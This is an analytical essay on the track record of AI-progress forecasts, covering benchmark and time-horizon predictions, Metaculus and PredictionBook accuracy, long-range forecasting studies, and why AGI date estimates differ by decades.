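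A commenter pointed out that this set has only 15 hard problems. The forecast of 14% therefore amounts to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. The panel was still too cautious, but the jump was smaller than it looks from the scores of individual models.

Another early test involves METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that an AI completes four times out of five. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. The record was 1.5 hours when Wave 8 opened on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes.

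The panel's forecast implied a slowdown. To go from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by 31 December, the 80% record would have to double about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had estimated that the related 50% horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that pace, the 80% record would reach about 5.8 hours by the end of the year.

The question is still open. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described further fast progress, which makes a final figure above the panel's medians likely, though the medians could still prove close. METR has also had to add much longer tasks to its test suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

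People who study AI progress professionally have also underestimated it. Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, made forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. By early March she had concluded that her software forecasts were far too conservative, as she explains in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that AI coding had improved faster over the previous three to five months than the group had expected.

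Extending a trend doesn't always produce accurate forecasts either. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers tasks that a model must do without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had forecast a time horizon of 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They now think GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, probably has a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. Their estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the test set.

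### Metaculus' record on AI

In 2023, Metaculus reviewed all 152 of its resolved AI questions. The community prediction had a Brier score of 0.207 on the 64 yes-or-no questions. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. An earlier outside analysis of a smaller set found a score of 0.237, compared with 0.126 for yes-or-no questions across the whole site. By either score, Metaculus users were much less accurate about AI than about most other subjects.

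Harder questions could account for much of that difference. Even an ideal forecast of an event with a 30% chance has an expected score of 0.21. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* calculated a score of 0.2027 for the community, close to the 0.2032 expected of perfectly calibrated forecasters giving the same probabilities. On average, Metaculus users were about as confident as they should have been, but they could not tell very well which events would happen.

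Still, 0.25 is an easy score to beat. About 70% of the questions on the site's main feed resolve "no", according to Metaculus. If the AI questions did the same, someone could answer 30% to all of them without reading any and score

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21,

which is almost exactly the community's score.

The community did better on the 88 questions about dates and quantities, scoring 0.096, while a flat probability curve would have scored 0.172. Metaculus calculated these scores by treating each curve as a set of yes-or-no forecasts, such as whether a value will be below 10 or below 11, and averaging the Brier scores of them all. Metaculus' staff wrote this review to answer criticism of the platform, so they had an interest in the result.

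*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found a weaker record. The foundation Open Philanthropy had commissioned 111 forecasting questions, and 69 had resolved by June 2023. On a logarithmic scale where a flat probability curve scores zero and higher is better, the forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on Metaculus. About 30% of the forecasts did no better than a flat curve. A Metaculus employee objected that many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before they resolved, which is rare on the site and makes them harder.

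Taken together, the tournament forecasts were neither too fast nor too slow, but they erred in opposite directions on different measures. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of AI publications. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, though that could be chance.

Prieto doubts that all of the measures other than tests are closely related to AI progress, so the results may not show that AI improves quickly on tests and slowly everywhere else. The computing questions relied mostly on a ranking of supercomputers that scientists mainly use for simulations, and some of the top machines lack the graphics chips that AI developers need. Counts of new papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also resolved before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

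### The AI Digest surveys

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast that year's AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that 421 people took part. Most had some experience in AI but were early in their careers. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so their views differed greatly from those of the typical LEAP expert.

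| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
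| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters did much better on benchmarks than Hypermind's did in 2021. Their best result, on FrontierMath, was partly luck, because early and late respondents made opposite errors that largely cancelled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was roughly 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and 10% too high among those who answered after it. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the leaderboard had 138 people from before the announcement and 275 from after.

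Some of the outcomes are also uncertain. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and Epoch AI later corrected the final score from 66.3% to 72.6%. The RE-Bench result comes from one model on five of the seven tasks, and a stronger model might have scored higher.

The largest error was on revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date, and the true total at the end of 2024 was nearer $6.4 billion. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, while revenue grew 4.8 times. Cotra, who came third in the whole survey, forecast only about $17 billion. Forecasters could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The answer fell within 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified but only 58% of those for revenue.

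On four further questions, forecasters estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. It dropped the fourth category, persuasion, from its framework in April, so that question could not be resolved. The weapons forecast was the least accurate. Many forecasters doubted that AI could invent a new kind of threat, and it apparently didn't, but OpenAI's criteria also covered meaningful help for people with only basic training.

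The 2026 survey, which included questions on benchmarks, revenue and public opinion, closed on 25 January. Its questions resolve based on the situation at the end of December.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

The AI Digest forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified and public concern about AI. Some people at the AI Futures Project, which is known for expecting AGI early, overestimated progress by more: Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen on RE-Bench, and Jonas Vollmer on SWE-bench Verified. All three still finished in the top 41 of 413. In early 2025, traders also gave about a 25% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI that year, which it did not.

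The worst misses on robots and deployment come from prominent individuals. In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla's robotaxis began carrying paying passengers in June 2025, with a small fleet in one city and an employee in every car. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still train and hire radiologists. Neither man gave a probability. People remember these forecasts because they were wrong, so they show how large such errors can be but not how common they are.

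Newer evidence concerns AI's usefulness in AI research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI has released about real research tasks inside the company. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's models completed with 80% success grew much more slowly than implied by either a straightforward extension of METR's trend or *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI soon automates AI research. Naam adds that the gap is widening.

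Between August and October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal records. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* contrasts that finding with a forecast from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

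I would not put much weight on either finding alone. Naam's covers five months at one company and uses little or no Anthropic data. METR's estimate is very uncertain, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public version. METR's estimate also covers progress only on well-defined tasks that are easy to check, and METR warns that it may exaggerate the real improvement. Naam's finding is about messier work, and AI could easily be ahead of forecasts on well-defined tasks but behind on messier ones.

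### Whether the errors share a direction

| Type of question | Usual error | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks of ability | Forecasts too low | SWE-bench Verified in 2025 (too high); RE-Bench and FrontierMath (about right) |
| Resistance to adversarial images | Too high | Only one result |
| AI company revenue | Much too low | Only one year |
| Computing power and publications | Too high | – |
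| Public concern | Too high | Only one year |
| OpenAI's risk ratings | Mixed | Weapons (too low) |

Only benchmarks have enough resolved questions, from enough different groups of forecasters, to generalize from. Forecasts of benchmark scores have mostly been too low, and superforecasters have predicted lower scores than experts have. The AI Digest results suggest that people who follow AI closely had largely stopped underestimating scores by 2025. LEAP's broader panel apparently had not, since its experts underestimated programming scores at the end of that year.

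The revenue result is evidence against the idea that AI exceeds forecasts on tests but falls short of them in the economy. Even people who expected transformative AI within a few years underestimated by almost half how much customers would pay for AI. Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness, but companies rarely spend billions on a product only because it scores well on benchmarks.

### Why resolved questions are a skewed sample

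A question about when something will happen can resolve early only if the event comes early. Imagine 100 milestones, each with a 10% chance of being reached in any year in which it is still outstanding. A forecaster who knows this gives each a median of about 6.6 years. After three years,

1 − 0.9³ = 27%

of the milestones have been reached. All 27 came years before her median, and anyone who looks only at them will conclude that she is always too pessimistic. In fact her forecasts are perfect. To see that, we have to include the 73 open questions and compare the 27 successes with the 27 she expected.

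Questions with a fixed date, such as the MATH score on 30 June 2022, don't have this problem, because they resolve whether progress is fast or slow. The Hypermind and AI Digest benchmark results are therefore better evidence than news that AI passed a milestone ahead of schedule. Even a fixed-date question gives skewed results if people score it early. LEAP's programming forecast was already too low months before its deadline, but if the record had stayed at 7%, nobody would have reported in January that the forecast was too high.

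Cotra's forecasts for 2026 have the same difficulty. She chose five tasks that she gave AI about an 80% chance of completing by the end of the year and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance, so she expected AI to complete roughly four of the first group and one of the second. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her assessment as of 13 August. AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest Olympiad problem, and had probably done a third, writing a simple visual novel. Among the harder ones, she counted a publishable mathematics paper as done in spirit, though AI may not yet be able to write it up well enough. No AI had come close to organising a wedding for 100 guests.

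She concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. That may be right, particularly for mathematics, but the three easier tasks and one harder task completed by August did not yet exceed what she had expected for the whole year. Her August count could include only successes, because no task could fail until December.

The choice of questions adds another bias. Forecasters need outcomes that are easy to check, so they favour tests with automatic marking. Developers can also train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers. Cotra makes a similar point about her own list of tasks, which she chose partly because they were easy to specify. Tournament organisers rarely ask whether an AI can manage a difficult employee or choose a good research topic, so slow progress on such tasks would hardly appear in the record.

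### From benchmarks to AGI dates

Accurate benchmark forecasts don't show whose AGI date is right, because someone can expect rapid progress on tests and still put AGI decades away if she thinks the tests miss most of what human workers do. The AI Futures Project notes that the AI Digest forecasters were about right on benchmarks and had a median of 2030 for human-level AI, which "naively" suggests that AI is on track for 2030. However, forecasters who expected human-level AI after 2030 did just as well on the benchmarks. Epoch AI gives them an average score of 0.059, compared with −0.014 for those who expected it by 2030, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. Chance could easily produce a difference that small.

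METR's November results give some reason to think the tests miss important abilities. METR asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI similarly says that RE-Bench's tasks give quick, clear feedback and involve little parallel work, unlike research on millions of lines of code.

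Even steady progress on one scale can mislead forecasters. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Forecasters who were surprised by fast progress on the shorter tasks would be wrong to expect the same surprise on longer ones.

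As with the four weak AGI tests, the last ability to arrive sets the date. Suppose AGI needs expert programming, reliable work over several months and good research judgement, and a forecaster expects these in 2028, 2032 and 2036. Her date for AGI is then 2036. If expert programming arrives two years early, in 2026, her date changes only if better programming also helps researchers solve the other two problems sooner. If it brings those forward by a year, her date moves to 2035.

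## Whether short-range forecasting skill extends to years and decades

Most AI questions that have resolved covered less than four years, while LEAP's median expert expects the panel to recognise AGI in 2050. Skill clearly helps over short periods. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could tell what would and would not happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, an advantage of about eight months. Very few studies have tested whether skill helps over decades.

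The best-known study of experts' forecasts is Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked specialists about events up to 25 years away, but few forecasts of more than five years had come due when the book appeared. The specialists struggled to outperform people from other fields, or to beat simple extrapolation when forecasting changes of leader, policy and economic indicators. Their accuracy fell as they forecast further ahead, and people sometimes cite the book as evidence that it declines towards chance five years out. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, checked the figures and found a smaller decline than that claim had led him to expect.

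### Forecasts scored after 25 years

In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and test a weapon within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast 40 possible border changes and secessions. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022.

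The table gives Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale, where lower is better. The "no change" rule always answers 0%. The "true frequency" rule gives every case the rate at which such events actually occurred, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Subject and years ahead | Experts | Non-experts | No change | True frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
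| Nuclear weapons, 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

Over 25 years, the nuclear experts' error was half that of a rule with the benefit of hindsight. They gave an average probability of 72% to events that happened and 9% to events that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for non-experts. On border questions, specialists had no advantage, and everyone's errors grew about two and a half times as fast per year as on nuclear questions. Tetlock and colleagues suggest this is because the science of building a bomb is much better defined than the politics of secession.

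These results show that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but the evidence is limited. Every "yes" on nuclear weapons came from India, Pakistan or North Korea, so the experts' lead rests largely on three countries. The researchers also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and they describe the period as placid. AI abilities, by contrast, change quickly, and AGI has never arrived before, so forecasters have no past frequency to work from.

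A question about nuclear war is more like a question about AGI, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in combat since 1945. In 1997, proliferation experts gave nuclear war an 11% chance within 25 years, and non-experts gave it 18%. The experts scored better because no war occurred. If one had broken out between 2007 and 2022, the experts would have scored worse, averaging 0.40 against the non-experts' 0.37 over the two forecast periods that have ended. A single event therefore determines which group looks more skilled, and the same will be true of forecasts of when AGI arrives.

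The forecasters also tended to raise their probabilities too little as the period lengthened. If an event has a 20% chance in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%, but most forecasters who started at 10% or more gave a lower final probability than this formula does. Tetlock and colleagues think the forecasters may have stayed too close to their first answer. Someone who forecasts AGI by 2030 and then by 2050 could make the same mistake, but the formula can't be used to check for it because there is no reason to think AGI is equally likely in every period.

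### Old predictions about technology

Muehlhauser concluded that we can learn very little from technology forecasts made in the 1960s and 1970s, although they might seem to offer a larger sample. He had searched for collections of forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, and commissioned a new study of them for the foundation Open Philanthropy.

Many long-range forecasts are too vague to mark as right or wrong. One from 1964 said automation would advance by 2000 from menial robot services to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". A program that passes IQ tests and does nothing else might or might not count. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is precise enough to score. But most forecasters, whether vague or precise, didn't say how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. Researchers also usually have no simple rule to compare the forecasts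 with, so they can't tell whether the correct ones were difficult to make.

Lists of failed AI predictions and lists of correct ones have the same defects. The Metaculus questions are an improvement because they have written criteria and numerical probabilities, but they will not provide a long-range track record for many years.

### Accuracy by distance on forecasting sites

Metaculus and PredictionBook, an older site for hobbyists, have thousands of resolved questions, some with forecasts made several years in advance. *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by the blogger niplav, analyzes about 48,000 readings of the Metaculus community prediction and 44,000 PredictionBook forecasts, made between a day and ten years ahead. The correlation between how far ahead a forecast was made and its Brier score was 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook, both practically zero.

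Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that the longest PredictionBook forecasts actually had the best scores.

| Time until the question resolved | Average Brier score on PredictionBook |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 0.162 |
| 1 to 3 years | 0.162 |
| 3 to 5 years | 0.149 |
| More than 5 years | 0.140 |

People ask different questions about the distant future than about next month, and some of the long-range questions are easier. If a site's five-year questions were about unlikely events and its one-month questions were about close contests, forecasters could score better on the five-year questions even if five years ahead were no easier to predict than next month.

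| | Score five years ahead | Score in the final month |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely events | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Close contests | – | 0.22 |
| Average of all forecasts | 0.09 | 0.13 |

Forecasts of the unlikely events improve as the answer approaches, but the site's average gets worse, from 0.09 to 0.13, because the contests only enter the comparison in the final month. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. A fair comparison follows the same question over time. When niplav did this, later forecasts were generally more accurate on both sites.

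Even a fair comparison of this kind is little help in judging AGI forecasts, because it shows that people learn as an event gets closer, not how much they know twenty years before it. Only 1,369 of the 47,548 PredictionBook forecasts that Rethink Priorities collected were made more than five years ahead.

In the same data, events happened less often than people expected, and the gap was wider for questions further from resolution. Rethink Priorities fitted a simple correction that lowers a 60% forecast to 55% for questions less than a year from resolution and to 41% for those more than five years away. A similar correction to AGI forecasts would push the dates much later. But PredictionBook's users often wrote their own questions, typically about striking events, and forecasts of AI benchmark scores have mostly erred in the opposite direction. Rethink Priorities treats the correction as a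 rough guide to the direction of the error.

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that prices on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket are pulled closer to 50% the further they are from settlement, which makes distant prices less informative. The cost of tying up money may explain some of this, so the calibration test in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) also uses prices adjusted for the delay.

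Metaculus users have no money at stake, but they may still prefer points now to points later. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) argues that this gives them a reason to misreport on questions with no fixed resolution date. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within 25 years. If it arrives, she expects to receive her score after about 10 years, and if it doesn't, after 25. With a logarithmic score and a discount rate of 4% a year, her best answer is

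0.5 × 1.04⁻¹⁰ / (0.5 × 1.04⁻¹⁰ + 0.5 × 1.04⁻²⁵) ≈ 64%.

An incentive like this would make the forecast dates for AGI too early. It is probably weak in practice, because the AGI questions offer so few points that hardly anyone can be answering them for the score.

### A test that needs no outcome

Researchers can check whether forecasters revise their estimates sensibly without waiting for AGI to arrive. If a forecaster gives weak AGI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028, but expects next month's news to lower her estimate to 45% on average, she should say 45% today. A rational forecast therefore has no predictable drift, because the expected value of tomorrow's probability is today's probability.

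Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, build a test on this principle. Let *p* be today's probability and *q* tomorrow's. The squared change, (*q* − *p*)², measures movement, and *p*(1 − *p*) measures uncertainty, which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Because E[*q*] = *p*, the expected movement is

E[(*q* − *p*)²] = E[*q*²] − 2*p*E[*q*] + *p*² = E[*q*²] − *p*²

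and the expected fall in uncertainty is

E[*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = *p* − *p*² − E[*q*] + E[*q*²] = E[*q*²] − *p*².

For a forecaster who updates correctly, movement and the reduction in uncertainty are equal in expectation at each step, so their totals over many steps are too. A forecaster who moves from 50% to 70% has a movement of 0.04, and her uncertainty falls by 0.04, from 0.25 to 0.21. If she then returns to 50%, her total movement is 0.08 and her uncertainty is back at 0.25. One round trip could be bad luck, but if she keeps making them, she is overreacting to news that turns out not to matter.

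For example, we can roughly estimate the probability that weak AGI arrives before 2028 by drawing straight lines between the quartiles Metaculus published for it.

| Date of the forecast | Chance of weak AGI before 2028 | Movement since the previous row | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 Jul 2025 | 55.5% | – | 0.247 |
| 31 Aug 2025 | 55.6% | 0.000 | 0.247 |
| 28 Oct 2025 | 51.8% | 0.001 | 0.250 |
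| 20 Jun 2026 | 42.6% | 0.008 | 0.245 |
| 26 Oct 2026 | 53.8% | 0.012 | 0.249 |

Total movement was 0.022, while uncertainty rose by 0.002, so the forecast moved by 0.024 more than its change in uncertainty justified. A rational forecaster could easily have produced this excess, although it looks like overreaction. For a single step, a rational forecaster's excess equals (1 − 2*p*)(*q* − *p*), which averages zero and can have either sign. With steps as large as those in the table, chance alone would typically produce a total about 0.017 above or below zero. The excess also depends on the date chosen, and is 0.015 for weak AGI before 2029.

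The test can't detect an overreaction in a single jump from 50%, because when *p* is 50%, the formula gives an excess of zero however far the forecast moves. This limitation applies to the collapse of 2022 and 2023, because the chance of weak AGI before the original median date was 50% by definition.

A single series is weak evidence for other reasons too. The Metaculus figure can move when new users join, even if nobody changes their mind. We also see this series only because the question is still open. The chance of weak AGI arriving before 2028 should fall as time passes without it, and a proper test would balance such cases with questions where the event occurred.

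Herding, in which forecasters copy one another, is even harder to identify. If forecasters stay close to the published median, it will move too little in response to news. If they rush to follow a few recent forecasts, it will move too much. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. A new benchmark score is usually weak evidence about the date of AGI, while the release of ChatGPT was probably much stronger, so both errors could affect the same forecast and partly cancel out. Researchers would need detailed histories of many questions to separate the two errors.

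### How many independent judgements there are

Forecasters who each update sensibly can still all be wrong together, because they read much of the same news and can see each other's median. Suppose each of *n* forecasters has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average adds up *n* individual variances and *n*(*n* − 1) shared terms:

Var(average) = [*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²] / *n*² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*].

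Adding people shrinks the second part, (1 − ρ)/*n*, but doesn't change ρ. Dividing σ² by the result gives the number of independent forecasters whose average would be equally accurate. The table gives this number for 1,800 people, about as many as have forecast weak AGI. The last column accounts for the extra weight Metaculus gives to recent forecasts, assuming all 1,800 people are still active.

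| Correlation between errors | Equivalent independent forecasters, equal weights | With Metaculus' weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,800 | about 160 |
| 0.01 | 95 | 62 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Even if the correlation between forecasters' errors is only 0.1, averaging a large crowd is about as accurate as averaging ten independent forecasters. This calculation applies to averages, and Metaculus describes its figure as a median, but a median doesn't remove an error that everyone shares either.

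The true correlation for AGI dates is unknown because it can't be measured until the outcomes are known. It is probably higher for distant events than for near ones. Rethink Priorities notes that long-range forecasts on many subjects depend on the same large forces, such as economic growth and relations between countries, and expects that the pandemic upset many predictions from 2015. A war over Taiwan could make nearly every AGI forecast too early.

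Forecasters can agree and still share the same error, because the spread of their answers shows only how much their individual errors differ. In the 25-year study, averaging forecasts improved accuracy most over the longest period, which suggests that individual errors were large and partly cancelled out. But the average 25-year forecast for nuclear weapons was still 6 percentage points too high, and asking more people with the same outlook would not have corrected it.

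### AI systems as forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute tests AI systems on ForecastBench, a continually updated set of questions about real events. On two rounds of these questions, the best language model on the leaderboard had Brier scores of 0.133 and 0.145, compared with 0.111 and 0.115 for the median of a group of superforecasters. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a more elaborate system whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', though the paper also calls ForecastBench a relatively easy test. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the institute announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably reached parity with superforecasters on the benchmark, in the same statistical sense.

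A reader of an earlier announcement by the Forecasting Research Institute objected that it compared a single model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member. An AI that matches the median may therefore already be better than most individual superforecasters.

Metaculus projected in February 2026 that AI could overtake the Metaculus community by April and its professional forecasters by mid-2027. On 5 September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author has worked with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches and does not conclude that AI equals human forecasters. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, says AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional forecasting questions.

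All of this evidence is short-range as well. The Cup's questions resolved within the season, and in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), an average of 38 days passed between forecast and outcome. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts consulted for it still thought AI was behind top superforecasters. Metaculus' oracle and superintelligence questions are both conditional on weak AGI.

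Hindustan Times reports that developers give their AI systems snapshots of old data and rerun past questions to see which changes improve the forecasts. This advantage of AI could eventually help with long-range forecasting. In principle, someone could give a system only data from 2016 and score its ten-year forecasts today, but current language models have been trained on text written since then, which may contain the answers.

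Adding AI forecasts to the crowd would not necessarily make its forecasts much more independent either. Most AI forecasting systems use language models from a few companies, and these models learn from much of the same text. Top human forecasters already use AI for research, so their errors could become more correlated as more of them rely on the same models.

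## Why the forecasts differ by two decades

We can't yet tell from long-range track records whose AGI date to trust, but comparing the forecasts closely can help explain why they differ. On 26 October 2026, Metaculus gave strong AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 8 November 2030. LEAP's experts, who answered in April and May, gave a median year of 2050, conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists.

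Other groups give dates between these two or earlier than both. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish AI papers. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, it collected the answers to its latest survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Those researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a forecast from the AI Futures Project, gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

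The table gives the chance of each milestone by the end of three different years. Where a source published only quartiles or a median, the table gives a limit on the chance, instead of a single figure, for dates beyond them.

| Source and date of answers | What has to happen | Who forecasts | Condition | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weak AGI, Oct 2026 | One system passes four tests | about 1,800 users | None | over 75% | over 75% | over 75% |
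| Metaculus, strong AGI, Oct 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including robotic assembly | about 1,900 users | None | 51% | over 75% | over 75% |
| Kalshi, Jun 2026 | A company says it has AGI | Traders | None | 73% | – | – |
| Lifland and colleagues, Nov 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | Six authors | No deliberate slowdown | at least 35% to 65% | – | – |
| LEAP, Apr–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI outperforms strong professionals in every office job | Experts | Removed (see below) | under 20% | 22% | 40% |
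| LEAP, Apr–May 2026 | The same | Superforecasters | Removed (see below) | under 40% | under 40% | over 40% |
| AI Impacts, Dec 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | AI researchers | No major disruption to science (2023 wording) | under 50% | under 50% | over 50% |
| AI Impacts, Dec 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | AI researchers | None stated | under 50% | under 50% | under 50% |

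### Removing the condition from LEAP's dates

The Metaculus median accounts for the possibility that strong AGI never arrives, but LEAP's median of 2050 doesn't. Multiplying LEAP's conditional probabilities by the 80% chance that the panel ever agrees gives a 40% probability by 2050 and an overall median of around 2057. Compared on the same basis, the forecasts differ by about 26 years instead of 20.

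Multiplying two separate medians gives only a rough answer. For example, three experts might give the panel a 95%, 80% and 50% chance of ever agreeing and, if it does agree, a 30%, 70% and 50% chance of doing so by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, and their product is 40%. But the experts' overall chances are 28.5%, 56% and 25%, with a median of 28.5%. If the first and third experts swapped their answers about 2050, the two separate medians would stay the same, but the median overall chance would be 47.5%. An error of that size would move LEAP's overall median by years, but not close to 2030.

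The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so a reader who thinks a slowdown is possible should lower them. For example, someone who accepts a 50% chance under that assumption, but sees a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent the milestone, should give only 0.7 × 50% = 35% overall.

### When people answered

Metaculus users can change their forecasts at any time. LEAP's panelists answered in the spring of 2026 and AI Impacts' researchers in December 2024, so news that only the later forecasters had seen could explain some of the gap.

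The delay explains little of the gap for LEAP. On 20 June 2026, six weeks after LEAP's survey closed, the Metaculus median for strong AGI was February 2033. Using that date instead of November 2030 narrows the gap by just over two years.

The forecast's age could matter much more for AI Impacts. Portfolio gives the survey's date for "every task" as 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The last change moved the date five years earlier in about 14 months. If it had kept moving at that pace, it would have reached about 2034 by October 2026. Nobody knows whether it did, but a difference between a 2024 forecast and a 2026 forecast should not be counted as a current disagreement.

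Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes "Platt's Law", an old joke that people always expect transformative AI about 30 years after the day they are asked. It compares forecasts for 32 narrower milestones in the 2016 and 2022 surveys and finds that the typical date slipped by three years over those six, half as much as it would have under Platt's Law. For "every task", the forecast has shrunk from 45 years away to 18, so researchers are no longer just repeating the same number of years.

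### How much the definitions explain

An AI could pass the strong AGI tests and still be a poor accountant, so a person could expect strong AGI in 2030 and LEAP's AGI in 2057 without contradiction. Looser definitions tend to produce earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the respondents, 22.3% thought AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years.

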